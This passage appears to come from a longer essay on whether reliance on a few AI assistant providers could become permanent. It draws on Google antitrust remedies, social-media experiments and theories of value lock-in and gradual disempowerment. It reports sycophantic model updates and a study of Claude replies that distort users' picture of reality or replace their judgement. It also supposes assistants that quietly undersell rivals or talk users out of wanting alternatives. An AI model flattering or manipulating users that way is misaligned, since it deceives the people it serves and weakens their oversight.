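AI assistants barely featured in the first trial, in 2023, but by 2025 Mehta thought they might threaten Google's hold on search. An Apple executive had testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) therefore covers AI too. For example, Google can't require phone makers to install Gemini as a condition of getting its app store, and its contracts to distribute Gemini have the same one-year limit.

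The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) limits these rules to products for which answering questions on a wide variety of topics is a principal function. An app that offered only romantic companions would probably fall outside them.

Mehta called the AI market "highly competitive", even though OpenAI had calculated that it held about 85% of the American market in December 2024. That share alone would give a concentration index above 7,200. He relied on other evidence, including the steady entry of new companies, plentiful investment and constant competition over quality. ChatGPT's share has since fallen considerably, so he seems to have been right that its position was less secure than its 85% share made it look.

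The remedies might weaken Google in search but still help ChatGPT, the largest assistant, stay ahead of smaller ones. The court named OpenAI among the companies that should easily keep their status as qualified competitors, which would entitle it to Google's data.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The Justice Department wants a ban on payments for default placement, and warns that Google could otherwise use its search profits to suppress the threat from AI. Two technology policy specialists argued in a brief that AI can't restrain Google's monopoly because the monopoly paid for Google's AI, according to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy over 21 AI model share* (2026).

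Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides had asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, but the court had set no date by 21 October. In *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*, the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, expected a hearing in early 2027. The group sees Gemini's growth as a sign that Google is extending its power from search to AI. That growth has also made the market for assistants less concentrated.

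### Products people would rather did not exist

Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, two of the economists behind the Bing experiment, had earlier helped run a similar experiment on Facebook, published as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They and their colleagues asked 2,743 American users how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks ending just after the 2018 midterm elections. They randomly selected some of the users who had asked for less than $102 and paid them to stay off it.

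People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent more time with family and friends. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is about as small as the fall in loneliness among people who gave up AI assistants. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views on political issues. So Facebook affected what its users thought, even if nobody at the company intended that effect.

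Several weeks after the experiment, people who had left Facebook for four weeks were still using its phone app about 22% less than the control group. Their friends had stayed on Facebook throughout, so the value of the network can't explain the difference. Part of their earlier use must have been habit, which the four weeks away weakened.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked whether users would prefer a product not to exist. College students in their experiments valued four weeks of TikTok at an average of $55, according to Brookings (2026). But the same students would have paid an average of $24 to switch TikTok off for everyone on their campus, themselves included. In an earlier summary with the same title, the Becker Friedman Institute put this payment at $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

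The two answers are consistent. A student who leaves alone loses out because everyone else carries on sharing jokes and gossip there. If the whole campus left together, there would be less to miss, and students would on average be better off.

Of these cases, this one gives the clearest evidence of societal lock-in, because people keep using something they would pay to get rid of. The evidence is limited, though, because students are among the heaviest users of TikTok, and agreeing to a month without it is easier than agreeing to abolish it. The average amounts also don't show that many students would have been sorry to see it go.

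### Why friends matter less to an assistant

TikTok and Facebook have strong network effects, meaning that they become more valuable to each user as other people join. An assistant works just as well whether or not a user's neighbours have it, so the benefit each extra user adds in Arthur's formula is close to zero. The smaller that benefit, the larger the lead a product needs before it draws in people who prefer a rival.

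Assistants have some indirect network effects. Colleagues share prompts and automated tasks, and programmers build tools for the assistant with the most customers. Providers can also learn from conversations, much as Google learns from searches. But the GPT-4o update that made the model's answers flattering showed that more feedback doesn't always make an assistant better.

People could fall into a collective trap with assistants for another reason. A student who writes her own essays may get lower marks than classmates who use ChatGPT, so she uses it too, though they might all prefer that nobody did. This pressure doesn't tie her to either ChatGPT or Claude, because it makes no difference to her which one her classmates use. Nobody seems to have asked students what they would pay to switch off every assistant on campus, though the method used for TikTok would suit that question.

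### When Meta removed the news

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, required the largest platforms to pay news publishers whose work appeared on them. Meta responded that August by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Google threatened to do something similar, but agreed that November to pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

A year after Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that the country's news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on the two platforms. Fewer than a quarter of Canadians knew about the block. Early traffic estimates showed almost no change in how much Canadians used Facebook. The publishers had depended on Facebook for readers far more than Facebook depended on their articles, which Meta said made up less than 3% of what people saw in their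 feeds.

In February 2021, Meta blocked news in Australia for about a week over a law similar to Canada's, and the government amended the law. Meta also blocked news in Canada, which did not back down, and that block was still in place after two years. A platform can therefore use the threat of withdrawal to bargain over laws, but governments don't always give in.

An assistant provider could make the same threat over a law on advertising or children's safety, and it would be most believable in a country where the provider earned little revenue. The threat would be weaker than in Facebook's case, because OpenAI's customers could switch to Gemini the same day if OpenAI left Canada, whereas Canadian publishers couldn't reach Facebook's users through any other company. It would be much stronger if the three largest providers all objected to the same law and withdrew together.

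A provider could also copy part of Meta's tactic by staying in the country but dropping one subject. It could refuse to discuss an election, for example. If Canadians' response to the news block is a guide, many people wouldn't notice.

### Keeping a phone number

Until November 2003, Americans who changed mobile carrier usually lost their phone number. The government then required carriers to let departing customers keep their numbers. Minjung Park measured the effect in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011). Within seven months, average prices had fallen by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. The largest discounts went to the customers whom carriers had most reason to keep. Even customers who stayed with their carrier could benefit, because carriers had to compete to keep them.

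Seán Lyons compared countries in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (2006) and found that letting customers keep their phone number when they changed provider lowered prices and increased switching only where the transfer took five days or less.

A phone number is easier to move than a relationship with an assistant, because it works the same way on the new network and every carrier has to accept it. A portability law for assistants would therefore probably ease switching less than phone number portability did, although people who use an assistant mainly for recipes and spreadsheets might need little else to switch.

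### Choosing a browser

In March 2010, Microsoft began showing European Windows users a screen that offered them rival browsers, as part of a settlement with the European Commission. A later Windows update left out the screen for about 14 months, affecting some 15 million people, and the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million. The mistake provided a rough test of how much the screen mattered. Mozilla reported that daily downloads of its Firefox browser through the screen fell by 63%, to 20,000, then rose to about 50,000 after Microsoft restored it.

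An extra 30,000 downloads a day, or about 11 million a year, was valuable to Mozilla. But many people who download a browser soon stop using it, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer was also losing users in countries without a browser choice screen.

Screens for choosing a search engine have had mixed results. A European one on Android phones had only a small effect, which fits the Bing experiment. In Russia, a similar screen introduced in 2017 helped Yandex, a domestic search engine that Russians already knew well, raise its share of Android searches from under 40% to about half. Choice screens seem to work when the default was keeping people from a search engine they already preferred, but they do little for one people have never tried.

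On that reasoning, a screen that let people choose an assistant when setting up a new phone would mostly help ChatGPT, because it is the best known. The screen could protect users from a phone maker that pushed its own assistant, but it would do little for a new provider.

### Incumbents that lost

MySpace lost its lead despite strong network effects. News Corporation bought its parent company for $580 million in 2005, and the following year MySpace was briefly the most visited website in the United States. Facebook overtook it in the US in 2009, and News Corporation sold MySpace in 2011 for about $35 million. Facebook had started at single universities, where it became useful to a student once a few dozen friends had joined. A rival could therefore win over MySpace's users one group at a time, without persuading everyone to leave at once.

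BlackBerry had loyal users, a popular messaging service that worked only on its phones, and deep connections to companies' email systems. Its share of American smartphone users still fell from about 43% in early 2010 to 6% three years later. iPhones and Android phones offered touchscreens and far more apps, and employees began bringing them to work. The barriers to leaving BlackBerry centered on email, so they mattered less once people wanted a phone for other things.

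Internet Explorer lasted longer. It had about 95% of the browser market in the early 2000s and came with every Windows computer. Microsoft then went five years without releasing a major new version. Firefox won over people who wanted a better browser, and Google's Chrome, launched in 2008, overtook Internet Explorer worldwide in 2012. Being the default on Windows probably slowed Internet Explorer's decline but couldn't stop it.

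In all three cases, people left for something visibly better, and the incumbent had been slow to match it. The same thing happened earlier in search, where Google displaced AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos with a clean page and better results (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). Liebowitz and Margolis would have predicted roughly this pattern.

But these companies are famous because they failed, so they don't show how often incumbents fail. Google has led search for more than twenty years, and Facebook has kept billions of users since it beat MySpace. The companies that replaced the failed incumbents also became dominant. Someone who switched from Internet Explorer to Chrome and from MySpace to Facebook stopped relying on two companies and began relying on two others. The market for assistants could likewise change leaders several times and stay just as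 concentrated.

### How assistants compare

| | Google Search | Facebook and TikTok | Mobile carriers | Assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Strong | Weak | Weak | Growing, but ChatGPT led without them |
| Network effects | Indirect, through data | Strong | Weak, since networks connect | Weak for individuals, stronger for teams |
| Stored data | Little that users would miss | Photos, posts and contacts | The phone number | Chats and memories, mostly movable as text |
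| Attachment | Little | To the people there | Little | To a persona or model, for a minority |
| Influence over beliefs | Through the ranking of results | Through the feed | Almost none | Through the answers themselves |

On the first three rows, assistants look easier to leave than Facebook and somewhat harder to leave than Google Search. Zou's survey found that four in five American users had tried a second assistant, which suggests that ignorance of rivals is also less of a barrier than it was for Bing, at least among paid survey respondents. If these were the only factors, a better assistant would probably win customers within a few years, as better phones and browsers did.

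These cases include no close equivalent to people's attachment to a chatbot. BlackBerry owners were fond of their phones, but they could take their friends' numbers to an iPhone and carry on the same friendships, whereas Rae couldn't move to another chatbot and keep the same relationship with Barry.

AI providers differ from earlier platforms in their influence too, because they can affect a user's decision to leave. MySpace users heard about Facebook from friends, in conversations that MySpace didn't control. A ChatGPT user who wonders whether Claude would suit her better may well ask ChatGPT. The provider has a more direct interest in that answer than in one about an advertiser's product, and an answer that slightly undersold a rival would be hard to tell from an honest opinion. Researchers could test for this bias by asking each assistant to compare itself with its competitors and checking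 the replies against independent measurements.

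## Whether the dependence could become permanent

Internet Explorer led the browser market for years but eventually lost its lead. Reliance on a few AI providers could likewise be temporary, even if it outlasted several attempts to end it. A bad arrangement that lasted forty years would matter a great deal to the people who lived through it, but saying that it would never end is a much stronger claim than saying that it would last for decades.

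Whether a population's reliance on a few providers becomes permanent depends less on how hard it is to escape now than on whether escape keeps getting harder. If there is a 10% chance each decade that something, such as a new technology or a law, ends the reliance, it has a 35% chance of lasting a century and about a one in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. But if each decade of reliance makes escape harder, so that the 10% chance halves to 5% in the second decade, 2.5% in the third, and so on, the reliance has about an 81% chance of never ending.

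### Values that stop changing

Value lock-in is a central worry of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may one day cool and set. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which he says that if lock-in is unavoidable, he would want the lasting values to be open-minded and exploratory, but that removing the risk altogether would be even better. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes three of his claims as contentious: that society is fairly easy to shape at present, that people can influence its future values, and that history tends to move from flexibility to rigidity.

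*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue the same goals for millions of years if it had enough force to resist rebellion and invasion. AGI means AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people can. Every empire so far has fallen or changed its beliefs. Rulers died, their successors disagreed with them, and later generations reinterpreted their instructions. A digital system doesn't have to age, and it can store many exact copies of its goals and compare them to correct errors. If a new situation raises doubts about what the founders meant, it can consult a preserved copy of an earlier mind.

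The essay discusses what would be possible, which is not evidence that anyone will build such an institution. Holden Karnofsky used a similar idea in his writing about this century's importance, and in *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

*What is lock-in?* quotes Riedel's definition of lock-in, in which a single decision-making agency sits at the top of the world order and its values never change. No AI provider is close to that. A florist who can't easily leave ChatGPT has a problem that a better rival, a court or a few evenings spent switching could solve, and her values may be unaffected. Value lock-in would also bind people who had never been customers, including people not yet born, and would leave them no alternative.

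### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could permanently lose influence even with no single ruler and no AI that wants power. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, organisations that replace people will outcompete those that don't, and people will lose bargaining power. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who no longer earn wages. These losses can reinforce one another, since wealthy AI businesses can influence the law, and films and articles made by AI can make it seem natural to hand more decisions to AI.

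Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, expect people to compete with teams of humans and assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win on speed but their work reflects the assistant's values more than the person's, important work could drift away from what people want while people still hold the jobs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) describes what might follow in government if officials treat human judgement as a delay and delegate more. They would lose the ability to assess the results, which eventually nobody could challenge, although citizens would still vote.

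People could be disempowered while remaining numerous and prosperous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts this disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A thousand competing companies could displace people as thoroughly as a few could, and competition might speed up the process. Concentration mostly affects who gains the influence that everyone else loses.

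### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either assume AI that doesn't do what people want or end with power in the hands of a few humans. If wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the machines. These owners could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to coordinate. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power, despite having AI that does what they intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

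One reply is that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. The British tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. However, British kings noticed that they were losing power, and Charles I fought a war over it and was executed.

Davidson's objection is less reassuring than it appears when the concern is reliance on a few providers. If a few owners kept control while everyone else lost it, humanity as a whole would not be disempowered, but most people would be in roughly the position that the lock-in claim predicts.

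Davidson also thinks that people could respond to problems as they emerge, with AI's help, and that handing decisions to a well-behaved AI could be good, since humans are often selfish or incompetent. But he describes a scenario in which warnings fail because most people don't want truthful advice. Although truthful assistants are available to everyone, people increasingly choose ones that flatter them and play down long-term risks. A minority keeps using the truthful ones, and the majority treats the minority's warnings as an attack.

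Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that such stories treat the public as onlookers. He points to reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat, and to a long history of revolt against new machines. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. These cases show that people resist more often than they succeed. The screenwriters won rules on AI in their contract, but power looms remained in use despite the Luddites' revolt.

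### What would have to hold

Reliance on a few providers would be most likely to last if those providers survived changes in technology, if people lost the skills and institutions needed to manage without them, if users came to prefer whatever the providers offered, and if companies or governments blocked rivals and reform.

A future assistant that is built into glasses or runs entirely on a phone could make today's apps look dated. Current providers' money, data centres and billions of stored conversations could help them survive such a change, and they could buy or copy a newcomer's invention. But BlackBerry also had money and loyal customers, and it still lost most of its market after touchscreen phones arrived.

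An arrangement can also outlast the companies that created it. Jedlička mentions the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between British railway companies over track width. Those companies are long gone, and diesel and electric trains have replaced steam, but most British trains still run on the winning gauge. He suggests that early choices about training and rules could leave similar "foundational imprints" on later models. For example, if every new developer trained its models partly on the output of older ones, a slant could survive the bankruptcy of the company that introduced it.

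The loss of skills and institutions is a more gradual danger, and it makes reliance on assistants harder to reverse each year. A town that closes its advice centre because everyone asks an assistant can't reopen it in a week, since the advisers have found other jobs and nobody has trained new ones.

People can recover a skill if somebody keeps a record of it and has a reason to pay for training. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s and brought the training back about a decade later, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone who replaces star navigation with GPS loses an ability but no power over her life. In their view, a lost skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. By that test, losing the ability to tell whether an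 argument is any good would probably disempower people, unlike forgetting how to format a spreadsheet.

Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, provide some direct evidence on whether users prefer replies that could weaken their control. They used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the assistant might distort users' picture of reality, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that depended on their values. In one pattern, people asked what to say to a romantic partner and received complete messages, with emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending. Severe distortion of reality, the most common severe problem, was a risk in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

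In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers couldn't tell why. Providers that train on these ratings could make their assistants both more controlling and more popular.

The ratings are weaker evidence about lasting preferences. People who rate replies aren't typical users, and they usually do it before they know how the advice turned out. Some people sent messages Claude had written and later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me". A provider may lose people if its advice keeps embarrassing them, but it is less likely to if the harm is too slow or slight for them to connect with the advice.

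Blocking rivals and reform would probably take political support as well as money. Jedlička imagines that the employees, suppliers and service firms whose incomes depend on the AI industry would form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" and defend the industry much as a mining town defends its mine. A government that relied on the industry for tax revenue and weapons might well side with them.

Differences between countries make a worldwide block much harder, though. The European Union, China and the United States have separate laws and interests, and Jedlička expects AI to spread through them at different speeds and in different ways. If one country became dependent on two companies, its citizens could see others managing differently. A government could censor that information, but it couldn't easily stop a foreign rival from building better assistants. For reliance to become permanent everywhere, the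 major powers would have to converge on the same arrangement, or one of them would have to dominate the rest.

### A provider vanishes overnight

If OpenAI disappeared tonight with its staff, models and everyone's saved conversations, but the data centres it used kept running, hundreds of millions of people would be trying Gemini or Claude by morning. Many would have to wait, because no rival keeps enough spare chips for a billion extra users. But the rivals could rent those data centres, and within weeks most people would probably be asking about recipes and tax forms again. Companies that had built software on OpenAI's models would face months of greater disruption, and anyone attached to a particular persona could lose it for good.

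If the largest provider suddenly disappeared, people's response would be better evidence of whether the dependence was permanent than the size of the disruption, since even a terrible disruption can end quickly. If nearly everyone moved to the two largest remaining providers, society would still depend on a few companies, and that dependence would be more concentrated. The dependence would weaken if hospitals and schools instead ran their own open-weight models and trained staff to work without any model.

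### A kind provider with an open door

A single provider could serve the whole world without locking people in as customers. It could be honest, charge almost nothing, never exploit what it knows about its users, and let anyone take their data and leave in a minute. If hardly anyone left because nothing else was as good, it would be odd to call their satisfaction a problem.

Being free to leave a provider matters less when there is no other provider to switch to. A user who dislikes the provider's views on euthanasia can leave, but she would then have no assistant while her colleagues kept theirs. That may be a serious disadvantage even though the provider charges her nothing to leave. A promise to let rivals start up would help only if investors thought a rival could attract customers from a nearly perfect service.

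Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel whenever he liked. They would have a similar worry about the provider's users, who are far freer than slaves but still depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. Owners die, sell their companies and change their minds. If the provider began to slant its answers, the freedom to leave would protect only the users who noticed.

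Even a well-meaning provider could be wrong. In 1850, one whose model was trained on the respectable opinion of the day might have explained to millions of people why women shouldn't vote. MacAskill's preference for keeping values open to change applies even when intentions are good, because people in 1850 could not have known which of their convictions later generations would find appalling.

### A population that wants no change

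Finally, suppose that assistants have shaped a population for forty years and that 97% of people say they want no change. Rival assistants are legal, but nobody starts one because it would have no customers. This isn't societal lock-in, because most people don't want another arrangement. Yet the population's reliance could last longer than any other kind, since no one would try to end it.

Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (1983) explains why the 97% may not settle the matter. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, because people adjust what they want to what they think they can have. The fox would say he loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him. In the same way, a population's contentment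 with an arrangement is a poor defence of it if the arrangement produced that contentment.

The people in the example may have stopped wanting alternatives because there were none, as the fox did with the grapes. Or their assistants may have talked them out of wanting alternatives over the years, which is closer to manipulation. Either could have happened without anyone at the provider intending it.

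Adapting to circumstances is often sensible, and as Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, few writers would ignore adaptive preferences entirely. A runner with a ruined knee might take up swimming and learn to love it. Another might persuade himself that running had always bored him. Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that what matters is whether the influence is covert, meaning that the person could not be aware of the real explanation for what she wants. The swimmer knows why he changed. The other man probably couldn't keep his new opinion if he admitted where it came from. Colburn doesn't object to every want that forms unconsciously, since hunger, for example, forms that way too.

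Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. One could apply this test by telling people how their assistants had shaped them, then asking again whether they approved of the dependence. If they still did, their approval would count for more.

A person's considered appraisal of her dependence might not be decisive, because the assistants could have shaped that appraisal too. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't feel so disobedient. On reflection she agrees with her husband, but her reluctance may be the part of her that her upbringing didn't shape. A person who is briefly irritated with her assistant,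 and then feels silly about it, could be in a similar position.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, concludes that even a well-informed person hasn't consented if the decision was never truly hers. Taken literally, that would rule out almost all consent, since everyone is influenced by parents, schools and friends in ways they don't notice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that any design, and therefore any assistant, affects what people come to want, and that public health campaigns deliberately try to change people's taste for cigarettes.

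A fairer test is whether people can find out how an assistant has influenced them and try living differently. Researchers could pay a random sample of volunteers to spend a year with a very different assistant, or with none, and then ask which life they preferred. The experiment that paid Google users to try Bing suggests that satisfaction with a familiar product can be shallow. If most volunteers gladly returned to their original assistant, the population's consent would deserve considerable respect, though it would deserve much less if the providers refused to allow the experiment.

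### Whether better AI would close the exits

On present evidence, permanent reliance on today's providers looks unlikely. Their market shares change quickly, open-weight models give large organisations another option, and courts and legislatures can intervene. But this evidence comes from a time when people still do much of the work of competing and governing, and more capable AI could weaken each of these protections.

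Market leaders have often lost their position because they were slow to improve. If AI did most AI research, the provider with the best model could use it to build the next one and pull steadily further ahead. Open-weight models might then fall too far behind to compete. Governments might also ban the strongest open-weight models, for example if those models could help someone make a biological weapon. Such a ban would be reasonable, but it would also protect the large providers.

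A state may find it harder to control a company whose assistant drafts the state's laws and runs its investigations. The state could also become less answerable to its own citizens. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because soldiers refused to attack the crowds around the Russian parliament. A government with automated police and weapons would need far fewer people to obey its orders. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI-assisted security forces would contain a revolt, but he also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky.

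The same abilities could help challengers. AI could lower the cost of building a rival assistant, move a company's software to another provider in an afternoon, and check millions of replies for a slant. It could also help voters or governments coordinate, as Davidson expects. Which side gained more would depend largely on who had the best models. A provider that kept them for itself and a few government customers could become harder to challenge each year, but leaving it could become easier if competitors, auditors and the public got similar models within months.

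### Water and insulin

People will presumably rely on treated water for as long as there are cities, and hardly anyone minds. Even when a dependence is permanent, its terms can change. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin for life, and three companies make most of the world's supply. Many Americans resented the price but still wanted the insulin. In 2023 a new law capped what people on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid for it at $35 a month.

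Lasting reliance on assistants could be acceptable for similar reasons. People would have to be better off with them, by standards they still held after learning how the assistants had influenced them. Society would also need a way to change the rules or replace a provider without cutting everyone off from assistants, and enough people who could keep hospitals and courts running during a failure.

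An assistant's advice is harder to inspect than a water company's water, because the assistant can answer each person differently. It could also persuade people that its provider needs no inspector, which a water company can't do with water. Ordinary regulation might therefore be nearly enough if people relied permanently on assistants only for tasks like translation or tax forms. If they also relied on assistants to decide how to vote, they would need competing assistants whose advice really differed, and the habit of consulting other people.
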